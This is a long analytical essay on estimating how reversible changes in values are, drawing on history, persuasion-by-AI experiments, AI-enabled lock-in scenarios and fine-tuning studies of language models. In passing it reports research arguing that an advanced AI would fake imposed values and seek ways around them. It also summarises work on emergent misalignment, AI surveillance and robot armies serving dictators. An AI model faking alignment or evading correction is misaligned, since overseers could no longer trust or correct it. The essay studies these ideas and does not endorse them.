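Some values seem to last far longer than two generations. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed the Jews for the plague and murdered them, while other towns left their Jews alone. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) compares how these towns treated Jews nearly six hundred years later. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as likely in towns with a medieval pogrom. The same towns gave the Nazi party more votes, deported more of their Jews, and sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

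A value can have a statistically detectable effect centuries later even though most places have abandoned it, at least in their behaviour. Towns with a medieval pogrom were six times as likely as other towns to see an attack in the 1920s, but if the rates were 6 per cent and 1 per cent, then 94 per cent of the towns with a medieval pogrom had no attack in that decade. Voigtländer and Voth also found that the link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, so an assessor can adjust for those factors.

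The economist Morgan Kelly doubts that many such traces are real. Neighbouring towns resemble each other in religion, soil, wealth and much else, so a map of almost anything shows patches. The patches on two unrelated maps will often overlap by chance, and a standard test that assumes towns are independent will then show a strong link. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly re-examined 27 studies from leading journals, replacing the historical cause in each with artificial noise that was patchy in the same way. In most of the studies, the noise commonly explained the modern outcome better than the real history did.

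Three hundred towns may amount to only a few dozen independent cases, the same problem as with the eastern European regimes. Kelly's result does not show that any particular study is wrong. Voth defended the field in a 2021 survey, *Persistence: Myth and Mystery*, and his 2012 paper with Voigtländer had already partly answered the objection by matching towns that suffered pogroms with nearby towns that did not. This removes differences between whole regions, and the link remained. The wide range of outcomes also helps, but less than it seems to, because votes, deportations and letters to a newspaper in the same town are not independent either.

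An assessor could not safely base an estimate of permanence on a persistence study that has no such check. Even a sound study only compares places, and she still has to find out how many of them reverted.

### How quickly persuasion by AI fades

At the other end of the scale, some changes may last only weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had about 77,000 British adults talk to language models that argued for a position on a political issue. When they asked some participants for their views again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift remained.

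If the effect kept fading at that rate, about 15 per cent would remain after two months and less than 1 per cent after five. But two measurements cannot show whether it does. An average of 39 per cent could mean that everyone had lost most of the change and was still reverting, or that 39 per cent of people had kept all of it and would keep it permanently. Researchers would have to measure the same people several times to tell which.

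In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked some 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. Perhaps people remember a good answer to their own argument better than a general case about housing policy.

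Assessors should be cautious about using either result to judge whether months of conversation with an AI could permanently change someone's values. Belief in a conspiracy theory is a factual belief, not a value, and a political opinion is often a mixture of the two. Both experiments also tested brief exchanges, after which participants returned to their ordinary lives. Someone who talks to the same system every evening doesn't get a month away in which the effect could fade.

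### The cases that are missing

Any list of past cases omits some, and the omissions can bias an estimate of reversibility in either direction. V-Dem's data on autocratic turns have gaps of both kinds. They exclude declines that citizens stop before they reach 0.10, so very quick recoveries go uncounted. Nord and colleagues also note that North Korea and Eritrea have never had much democracy to lose. Two of the world's most durable autocracies are therefore not counted among the countries that failed to recover.

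Memory is a worse source of cases than a dataset. Asked to name major changes in values, most people would mention Christianity, Islam or the abolition of slavery, all of which lasted. Few would think of the Cult of the Supreme Being, which Robespierre introduced as France's civic religion in the spring of 1794 and which barely outlived his execution that July. Because people forget the changes that did not last, an assessor who works from memory will conclude that changes in values are usually permanent.

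The opposite error, underestimating how often changes are permanent, arises when a change removes the people who would have shown that it was permanent, such as addicts who die before anyone can survey them. Similarly, a survey of present-day believers in persecuted religions would find a survival rate of 100 per cent, because it would omit religions that had died out, such as Catharism.

The best protection is to choose the cases without looking at their outcomes. For example, an assessor can take every constitution adopted between 1950 and 1960, not just the famous ones, and find out what became of each. Some will have poor records. She should keep those in the count and calculate the reversal rate twice, once as if all of them had been reversed and once as if none had.

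## When past cases mislead: institutions run by AI

A historical rate of reversal applies to a new case only if the causes of past reversals can still occur. After making an estimate, an assessor should list those causes and ask which will still operate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman did this for governments, and the list below extends theirs.

| Cause of past reversals | Example | What could remove it |
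|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | China changed course after Mao died in 1976 | Rulers who do not age |
| Imperfect teaching of the young | East and West Germans' views of the state differed least among the young | The power to choose what the next generation wants |
| Disloyal officials | Army officers ended Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 | AI systems that do the officials' work |
| Rebellion | Iranians overthrew the Shah in 1979 | Force that no crowd could resist |
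| Outside rivals | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the war | A world government, or defences that no rival can break |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Nothing important left to invent |
| Plain error | Fidesz wrote election rules that favoured the strongest party, and they later helped Tisza | Much better forecasting |

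An analyst can adjust a historical rate of collapse by removing the causes that no longer apply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that regimes of a certain kind used to fall at a rate of 5 per cent a year. Disloyal officials accounted for two of those five points, and death, rebellion and outside rivals for one each. The chance that such a regime would fall within twenty years was 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If a new regime of the same kind does not depend on human officials, its rate is 3 per cent a year and the chance is 46 per cent. If its leaders are also safe from death and rebellion, the rate is 1 per cent and the chance is 18 per cent.

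The causes treated separately here often work together. Crowds tend to win when soldiers refuse to shoot, so replacing the soldiers would also make rebellion less likely to succeed. Removing a single cause can also matter less than people expect. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, presumably because most lose power in some other way first.

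### Storing values without loss

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove nearly all of these causes at once. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim people could then build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years, but they say much less about whether anyone would build one.

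The argument begins with memory. The Bible preserves what its writers recorded, but nobody can ask them about gene editing. With AGI, the founders of an institution could store a mind that understood their values well enough to apply them to new cases. This mind might be a digital copy of a founder's brain, or an AI that had questioned the founders at length about borderline cases.

The least speculative part of the argument is that such a mind could be preserved accurately, because it would be a computer file and computers can copy files exactly. If a given digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in each of five copies, the chance that it is wrong in most of them is about one in 100,000. More copies make that chance smaller, and keeping them on different continents prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

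The economist Robin Hanson doubts that permanence of this kind does much to keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* on the blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, but he writes that it "consistently rots". An unaltered program can stop working because the machines and programs around it have changed. A stored constitution could fail in the same way. After a thousand years, its guardians might recover every word and the mind meant to interpret it, but still get no clear answer about their own world.

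### AI systems that pursue the stored values

Stored values have no effect until somebody acts on them. Human officials have wishes of their own, so the institution would need aligned AI systems, meaning ones that reliably pursue its goals. The rest of the argument depends on this assumption. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. It would need only human-level AI, and without competitors it could use slow, expensive methods to check each system. Its founders might also accept AI that shared most of their values, since the alternative would be to trust many generations of descendants.

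They think this easier version is probably solvable, given enough time and money. If nobody solves it, they expect misaligned AI to end up in control. So an assessor who thinks alignment is impossible should not simply return to the historical rate of reversal, because that rate comes from governments run by humans.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), by contrast, predicts that authoritarian rulers will fail to align autonomous AI and will become less secure, because AI agents can break the law and nobody can threaten them into obedience. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests why alignment might fail. It argues that a sufficiently advanced AI will treat values that developers impose under threat of modification as external constraints, pretend to hold them and look for ways around them. A dictator who had replaced his officials with such systems would again have disloyal officials, and they might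 be better at hiding it. These are predictions, however, and experiments in which researchers retrain models are a better guide.

### Resets and majority votes

An AI that starts with the right values could lose them as it learns. Human values seem to consist of many intuitions and habits of thought spread through the mind, and if AI is similar, new experience might change its goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly describes the values of living things as spread throughout the organism and often in conflict, with no separate module that an engineer could seal off. AI training texts also express many different values.

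Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's remedy is to give little power to any system that has been learning for a long time. For an important decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original AI and tell it only what it needed to know. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. The institution would often reset the systems that did its everyday work and have systems with less exposure to new information supervise them.

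A majority vote among copies of an AI can correct for random drift. If each of eleven copies independently has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted far enough to give the wrong answer, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 0.03 per cent. But the copies are very alike, so an argument that misleads one may mislead all eleven, and they would then vote unanimously for the wrong answer. The institution could test for this by giving the copies the same facts in different orders and checking whether they still agreed. If an argument kept misleading its systems, the institution could stop them from considering it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, and perhaps technological progress too.

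An institution's option to halt philosophical inquiry matters because reflection might lead institutions with very different starting points to similar values, for instance if there are moral truths to discover. An early lock-in would then make little difference in the long run, as long as the institution kept reflecting. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that this could happen, in which case their claim that AI could preserve many different sets of values would hold only for institutions that refused to investigate certain questions. An assessor should therefore treat a ban on some kinds of inquiry as a warning sign in itself.

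Resets also do not settle whether values survive when the institution upgrades its AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a rule under which an AI refuses to help build a successor unless the successor will keep certain guarantees. It notes that steering behaviour across many generations is presumably harder than steering a single system. If each handover has a 99 per cent chance of preserving a value, the value has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred handovers. Comparing every successor with the original would stop small changes from adding up, but the original may not be able to judge a far more capable system. An institution with no rivals could avoid the problem by never improving its AI.

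Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. They are less sure of this, and of alignment, than of the rest of their argument, because they cannot rule out every source of drift.

### Dominance

An institution with perfectly stable values could still lose a war or fall to a revolution. The last part of the argument therefore requires the institution to start with uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal AI systems would run the army, the farms and the power stations, so a general strike would achieve nothing.

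The institution could also assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, the annual cost would be about $880 after twenty years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only need to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from escaping into space.

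Hanson questions whether anyone would achieve such dominance. He writes that immortality does not produce it, since people thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete constantly. He finds only one scenario in MacAskill's book that might produce lasting dominance, in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he is sceptical of it. His doubts do not refute Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who assume dominance without predicting it, but the chance of dominance greatly affects the probability of lock-in. Suppose an assessor gives dominance a 20 per cent chance, alignment a 50 per cent chance if there is dominance, and control of drift a 60 per cent chance if there are both. The chance of all three is then 6 per cent, even though she considers each step feasible.

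MacAskill would like humanity to reflect for a long time before it makes any permanent choice, under institutions strong enough to limit competition between values in the meantime. Hanson also worries that a central power strong enough to limit that competition might itself lock values in.

### Other ways for values to persist

MacAskill adds several mechanisms that do not depend on an AI enforcing a constitution. If people stop ageing, the same individuals could hold power indefinitely. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

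Rulers might also design their successors and their subjects. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and that people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then make his citizens approve of him and would not need to watch them. They might have every practical means of going back, but none of them would want to. Choosing children's preferences could also harm free societies if moral progress depends on young people who do not fully share their parents' views. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar danger that involves no dictator, in which governments write the values of 2026 into AI systems that allocate resources, and the systems outlast the moral views behind them.

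People who could edit their own minds might make a belief or a loyalty permanent. Technology might also make territory much easier to defend than to conquer. If that were true of star systems, whoever settled one first could keep it for as long as they liked. The original division of space would then have a lasting influence, even if no single power ruled everywhere.

### Lock-in escape velocity

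Leaders could start without any of this technology. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those ten years to make a further twenty very likely, then the twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket moving fast enough never to fall back to Earth.

Suppose the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power at each stage. Their chance of getting through ten stages is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and by then they will have ruled for 10 + 20 + 40 + … + 5,120 = 10,230 years. A government that faced a 10 per cent risk every decade would have practically no chance of lasting that long. If the leaders also learn from experience, so that the risk halves at each stage, the chance that they never lose power is about 81 per cent.

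An assessor who judged each stage separately could approve one after another. Suppose her test gives a warning when the chance of return within fifty years is below a half. The leaders first ask for ten years of emergency powers, and she approves because the powers will expire long before her deadline. Ten years later they ask for another twenty, and twenty years after that for another forty, and she approves both requests for the same reason. The length of the term first fails her test in year 70, when they ask for eighty years and no longer need her approval.

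Her mistake was to assume that each grant of power would end on its expiry date. Before the first grant, she should have asked how likely the leaders were to use it to obtain the next one. If they have a 90 per cent chance of getting each extension, the chance that they are still in power after fifty years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. That leaves only a 19 per cent chance of return, so the first request should have produced a warning even though it was for just ten years. She can look for powers that would help the leaders obtain an extension, such as control over the body that grants it, or a surveillance system that would outlast the emergency.

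### Whether the effects would wash out

Some philosophers think the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that nobody can justifiably believe that an action available today will have more than a negligible good influence a billion years from now. Even if people locked in good values, a 1 per cent chance of disruption every million years would leave those values only about a 0.004 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of lasting a billion years.

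MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not guarantee more of it. A roulette ball moves unpredictably, but it always ends up in a slot. The two philosophers disagree partly about whether the risk of disruption would stay constant or fall towards zero. An assessor looking decades or centuries ahead doesn't have to settle this. At a risk of 1 per cent per million years, locked-in values would have a 99.99 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years, so they would be effectively permanent for anyone living under them.

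### Which causes of reversal are weakening now

People still die and others succeed them, since nobody has found a way to stop ageing. Parents and governments still cannot choose what children will value. Developers can copy an AI model exactly, but each new version comes from new training, which may not preserve the old model's values. New technology is not slowing down either. James Tillman, writing for Forethought in November 2026, thinks AI progress has sped up, probably because companies have learned to improve a model's answers by letting it do more computing on each task. New technology may help a government or its opponents, but it makes a settled order less likely to last.

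Institutions run by AI also still make plain errors. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that any system for predicting who is dangerous must set a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the police harass innocent people, and if it is too high, they miss real opponents. In a population of a million with ten real threats, a system that is 99 per cent accurate will flag about ten real threats and 10,000 innocent people. A second check of the same accuracy would cut the 10,000 to 100 if its errors were independent of the first check's, so the paper's claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is too strong.

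Independent errors are hard to get when people hide what they think. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) includes the abstract of a study of censorship in China. The study found that AI censors less accurately where there is already more repression. The loss of accuracy was larger in crises, and extra data did not easily fix it. But *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems across different kinds of regime, finds that the features that enable authoritarian control, such as centralised data and weak oversight, do not depend on advanced or accurate AI.

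Officials can still be disloyal or serve themselves. In 2022, during a banking scandal in the Chinese province of Henan, local officials reportedly used Covid health codes to stop depositors from travelling to protest, turning the codes red. Lian argues in the October 2026 issue of the Journal of Democracy that even autocrats with excellent surveillance need people to enforce their orders, and that these people can shirk, defect or disobey. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that AI could replace even a ruler's loyal supporters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a dictator could build an army and a police force of totally loyal robots. If either forecast came true, autocrats would depend much less on other people.

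Rebellion still happens, with mixed results. In November 2022, protests against pandemic restrictions spread across China, and the government eased the rules on 7 December, though it was also under economic strain. In January 2026, millions of Iranians protested despite AI cameras that the government had installed to enforce its dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime may have killed more than 30,000 people. They say it survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, so it needed men who were willing to shoot.

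Of these causes, the influence of foreign rivals shows the clearest signs of weakening. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Such comparisons are becoming harder to make. According to Fortune (2026), V-Dem's 2026 report finds that democracy has fallen to levels last seen in 1978 and that many of the world's 92 autocracies are becoming more repressive. AI is not necessarily the reason. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that AI favours autocracies.

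Military competition continues, but it may become more one-sided. A Forethought podcast from November 2026 discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once the Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then shut its rivals out of space. Those rivals could respond by jamming or hacking American satellites or by attacking launch sites. Avi Parrack, a guest on the podcast, expects the United States to build the ability to exclude its rivals but refrain from using it.

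## Estimating reversibility from a trial: changing values and changing them back

If the causes of past reversals no longer apply, or there are no similar past cases, an assessor can sometimes make the change on a small scale and see what it takes to undo it. She first measures the values of the participants and of a comparison group that will not undergo the change. Then she introduces what causes the change, measures again, removes the cause, and waits to see how far the participants return to their old values on their own. If they don't return fully, she tries to restore the old values and records how much effort it takes. She can then reintroduce the cause briefly to see whether the change returns faster than it first appeared.

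Suppose the town tries a casino for three summer months. Beforehand, 70 per cent of residents disapprove of gambling, both there and in a similar town nearby. By the end of the summer, the figure is 58 per cent in the town and still 70 per cent nearby. A year after the casino closes, it is 66 per cent in the town and 68 per cent nearby, where phone betting has spread. The gap between the towns has shrunk from 12 points to 2. When the casino reopens the next summer, the gap returns to 12 points within a month.

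| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for the town |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the change undone | 1 − (remaining gap ÷ widest gap) | 1 − 2/12 = 83% |
| Relative cost of return | Months per point of return ÷ months per point of change | 1.2 ÷ 0.25 = 4.8 |
| Ease of relapse | Time the change took at first ÷ time it took again | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 |

Without the second town, the assessor would have taken 70 per cent as the target and concluded that only two thirds of the change was undone. Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut their phone use, and by the first measure those people had undone about 79 per cent of the change between three and six weeks after the payments ended. Effort can be measured in time, money, hours of counselling or steps of training, depending on the case.

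In a trial, the researcher usually notices the change in values and decides when to reverse it. The result therefore mostly helps estimate the last factor in the formula for the chance of return, which is whether people can go back. To learn whether they would want to, she can remove the cause of the change, leave the participants free to choose, and count how many ask for help returning.

### Training a language model one way and back

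AI models allow the cleanest trials because researchers can give identical copies of a model different histories. A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely it is to produce each possible next word. Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. At each step of training, a program compares the model's predictions with a few examples and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the match. Researchers can test the copies after every step and count the steps it takes to change a model's values and to change them back.

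Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that such models are easier to train back than forward. They fine-tuned three models on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the data. They had the copies answer new questions, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones (forward) and later copies to imitate earlier ones (back). In all 27 comparisons, training back produced a lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text it is learning from. The largest difference was 0.227 for training back against 0.323 for training forward, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721.

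The consistency of this result is more impressive than its size. But the two directions used different texts, and any model has a lower loss on more predictable text, so some of the difference may come from the texts rather than from a pull towards the old state.

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models to write film reviews, first on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples and then on negative ones. The models that had seen more positive examples lost their positivity faster and ended up more negative. Positivity also fell more steeply at first in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

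Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further. In their theory, further training disturbs what a model learned from each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pre-training used 1,000 times as much text as fine-tuning, a little new training would disturb the effects of fine-tuning roughly 1,000 times as much as those of pre-training. The result depends on an assumption about how the texts are distributed, and they acknowledge that this assumption needs testing. If the result holds, a harmful change introduced by brief fine-tuning should be fairly easy to reverse, but so should the fine-tuning that developers use to make models safe.

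### The same score in a different state

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, added a test of relapse. They trained three models in one direction, for instance towards safe answers, then back, and then in the first direction again. They started the third stage from the point on the way back where a model's score almost exactly matched its starting score. For safe answers and film reviews, the two scores differed by less than half a percentage point. In the third stage, the models moved quickly in the first direction again, however long the first stage had lasted.

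By the first measure, the change was completely undone. Yet the models learned faster the second time, and the longer the first stage, the faster they learned. Huang and colleagues also found a trace of the first training in the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B. In one run, the original model gave each word or part of a word in the safe answers a typical probability of 25 per cent. After safety training and a return to the original safety score, the figure was 32 per cent with 128 steps of safety training and 35 per cent with 1,024. The trace appeared in all three runs of every task, though in the harmful-advice task it grew less regularly with the length of training.

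A model can recover its score without returning to its earlier state, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model can answer a question in three ways, and its score is the chance that it gives an acceptable answer.

| Answer | Before training | After training there and back |
|---|---|---|
| A (acceptable) | 30% | 10% |
| B (acceptable) | 20% | 40% |
| C (unacceptable) | 50% | 50% |

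The score is 50 per cent both times, but the model now strongly prefers B to A. Suppose that researchers train it on B again. If each step acts directly on the model's leaning towards each answer, a small step raises the score by an amount proportional to

c × (b + c − a² − b² − c²)

where a, b and c are the probabilities of the three answers. This comes to 0.16 before the first training and 0.24 after the return, so the change starts 1.5 times as fast the second time. A test that counts only acceptable answers could not detect the difference in advance.

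Huang and colleagues recommend against auditing a model by its behaviour alone. Their experiments fit their theory but do not measure the forces it describes, and the experiments cover only small models and limited fine-tuning. They also found that models trained to refuse harmful requests with one stock sentence lost this behaviour faster than models trained on varied answers. An assessor can check the variety of the examples before any training begins.

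Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, separated behaviour from internal state in another way. They edited the weights of five models directly, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 per cent to 6 per cent. They then fine-tuned the models on a general dataset in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal, and the refusal rate rose to 61 per cent. Averaged across the models, the fine-tuning undid 69 per cent of the edit's effect on behaviour but only about 1 per cent of its change to the weights.

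The models had evidently come to refuse through some other mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. Inspecting only the weights would therefore have suggested that the edit was still fully in force, even though the models' answers suggested that it was mostly gone. The share undone also varied from 44 per cent in one model to slightly over 100 per cent in another, so a trial on one model is a poor guide to the next. A different kind of fine-tuning, which rewarded answers that a scoring model rated highly, undid only 2 per cent of the effect. It used different data, so the comparison does not show which method makes the change easier to reverse.

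### When the easy way back closes

A model can keep an ability for a while after it stops showing it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step of English-only training. For a while it could still understand French, and it recovered the language at once when the researchers reintroduced French text. After about a hundred steps its understanding of French began to decay, and it relearned the language much less readily.

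Luo and colleagues explained the delay using a model trained on an artificial grammar, where it was far longer. Training pushes a model's output consistently in one direction, so after *t* steps of size *s* the model has moved a distance of about *st*. The unused knowledge is eroded only by random variation between steps. Random steps partly cancel, so they move the model a distance of only about *s*√*t*. Moving a distance *d* therefore takes about *d*/*s* steps with a consistent push and about (*d*/*s*)² steps with random variation. If the steps are a tenth as large, the behaviour takes ten times as long to change, but the underlying knowledge takes a hundred times as long to fade. Luo and colleagues varied the step size over a tenfold range and found both patterns.

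Return is thus easy for a period, but the model's output does not show when that period ends. The bilingual model wrote almost no French both before and after its knowledge of French began to decay. A trial should therefore include attempts to change the values back after several different delays. Luo and colleagues could also prolong the period, or even prevent the loss, by penalising the model for moving far from its original weights. Their experiments concerned knowledge of a language rather than values. In larger models that write computer code, they saw the same delay only in some cases.

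Weaker evidence suggests that strong training pressure has effects that last after the pressure falls. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained models to prefer one of two answers, with a setting for how strongly to press the preference. One group of models had 200 steps at a low setting. Another had 200 steps at twice that setting, then 200 at the low one. If lowering the pressure undid its effects, the groups should have ended up alike, but the first averaged +0.29 on a logic test and the second averaged −0.12.

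That looks like hysteresis, but there were only five runs of each kind, and the logic test had only three questions. The chance of so large a difference arising by luck was 3 per cent under one statistical test and 6 per cent under another. The second group also had twice as much training, which alone might explain its lower score. A researcher could rule this out by giving the first group 400 steps at the low setting. Even then, the result would be about reasoning ability, not values.

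A trial that records values throughout the change and its reversal can report hysteresis as a single number. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) uses the area between the outward and return curves, which is zero if the system retraces its path. The AI agent in the study had a simulated mood that lagged behind events. The area was zero without the lag and grew from 4.4 to 21.2 as the lag increased. Because the researchers built in the lag, this result demonstrates the measure but isn't evidence that language models naturally show hysteresis.

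### Reversing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The change spreads far beyond the examples, so it resembles a change of values more closely than the loss of a language does.

Misalignment can look very easy to reverse. Huang and colleagues found that a few steps of training on good advice removed most of it, and that a few steps on bad advice brought it back. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also describes an almost immediate recovery, but attributes most of its speed to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. The researchers could still move models back and forth repeatedly after matching the lengths, though the result with unmatched lengths had exaggerated how easy recovery was.

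How fully a model's values seem to return also depends on the questions used to test them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and then on helpful, honest and harmless answers. The second round greatly reduced misalignment on the standard test questions, but some misaligned behaviour persisted even after 10,000 good examples when a prompt resembled the insecure-code training. A trial should therefore test for return with prompts that resemble the original training as well as with neutral ones.

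Two reasonable tests can disagree about whether a model has returned to its original values. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest. One version of the method lowered the misalignment rate to 24.2 per cent, undoing 41 per cent of the increase. It also raised the honesty score to 79.4 per cent, for which the same formula gives 329 per cent. The model scored higher on honesty than it had at the start but still gave misaligned answers about a quarter of the time. An assessor should choose her measure before seeing the results, because otherwise she can pick the one that gives the result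 she wants.

The best way to reverse a value change may depend on what else the first training damaged. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), retraining a model on one narrow skill reduced misalignment after two kinds of bad training that had weakened that skill, but not after a third kind that had improved it. Someone who tried only this method after the third kind of training might wrongly conclude that the change was permanent.

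### What a saved copy can restore

Developers can avoid retraining if they have kept a copy of the old weights. Loading the copy restores the earlier model exactly, including dispositions that nobody has thought to test, and takes far less compute than retraining. OpenAI reversed the flattering version of GPT-4o this way.

Without a full copy of the original model, it is less certain that its values can be restored. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) finds that removing several concepts from a model one after another gives results that depend on the order, especially if the concepts overlap. Partial restoration can still help. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that replacing the output of five small components in each misaligned model with the output of the same components in the original substantially reduced misaligned answers.

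A saved copy also lacks anything useful the model has learned since, and it helps only if somebody notices the mistake and wants to load it. If the developer has published the changed model's weights, other people can keep using that version whatever the developer does.

Restoring a model does not undo its influence on people. If a faulty model had shifted its users' political views as durably as the models in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues did, replacing it the next morning would not have reversed the shift. Someone who had resigned from a job on the advice of the flattering GPT-4o would not have got the job back when OpenAI restored the old version. An assessor should therefore estimate the chance of return separately for a model and for its users, because it may be close to 100 per cent for the model and much lower for the users.

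### Why trials tend to make return look easy

A trial usually differs from the real change in ways that make it easier for people to return to their old values. A failure to return in a trial is therefore stronger evidence about the real change than a successful return is. In a small trial, everyone may also return by chance, even if a sizeable minority of people would not.

Small trials miss the pressure that builds up when everyone changes together. In Puffert's example of two competing technologies, a trial with 15 buyers would be too small for either to gain the lead that causes lock-in, even if lock-in were certain in the full market. If only one street in the town had gambled for the summer, its residents would still have been surrounded by disapproving neighbours. When the effect depends on neighbours, the assessor should compare whole towns, although she will then have fewer cases.

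Participants also know that they can leave, which may make them change less. Suppose that Aneri joins the police for three months while the council keeps her conservation job open. She has little reason to adapt her values to police work, and may spend the time looking forward to her old job. If she had resigned from the council, she would have had more reason to adapt. The assessor could guarantee some participants a way back, give others only a likely one, and see whether the second group changes more. The assessor could not fairly trap anyone to find out what happens when there is no way back.

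Slow changes may not have time to develop during a trial. In the illustration of the gambler, the habit is still fairly weak after ten months, so a trial of that length would make quitting look much easier than it eventually becomes. Similarly, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that a method for preventing emergent misalignment in a language model worked well when the researchers went through the training data once, but the misalignment re-emerged when they trained for longer. An assessor can run trials of several lengths and check whether the change is still getting harder to undo in the longest. If it is, she should not assume that the real change will be as easy to undo as the trial was.

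The trial itself may also have irreversible effects. Nobody should addict volunteers to heroin to find out how many recover. Milder trials carry some of the same risk. If people resemble the models that Huang and colleagues retrained, participants who seemed to have fully reverted would still be easier to change the next time. Researchers can reduce the danger with AI by experimenting on a copy that no user can reach and deleting it afterwards. For human values, they can study people who have already undergone the change, as Robins did with soldiers returning from Vietnam, or try the idea first on simulated users.

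The town's summer casino would leave behind croupiers who want their jobs back and customers who miss it. Before it opens, the council could write the closing date into the licence, hire staff only for the season, and require a new vote before any second summer.

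## Estimating reversibility from a model: thresholds and simulations

When a change in values has no precedent and cannot be tried safely, an assessor can build a model of it by making explicit assumptions about what moves people's values and working out what would follow. The model can include the pressure that builds up when everyone changes together, which small trials leave out. She can also simulate decades of change and then remove the cause to see whether the change lasts. But the result depends on the assumptions, and a small error in one of them can determine whether the change seems to fade or to last.

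### When users and an AI learn from each other

Developers train language models partly on what users write and prefer, and users then learn from the models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled this loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their model, everyone tries to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps taking measurements, which are right on average but contain random errors. At every step, the users tell the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines their reports and broadcasts the result, and each user combines the broadcast with her own measurements. Users do not talk to one another.

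A user and an AI therefore count the same evidence repeatedly. The user treats the AI's answer as independent advice, although it partly repeats what she told it earlier. She becomes more confident and tells the AI so, and the AI treats her confidence as new evidence.

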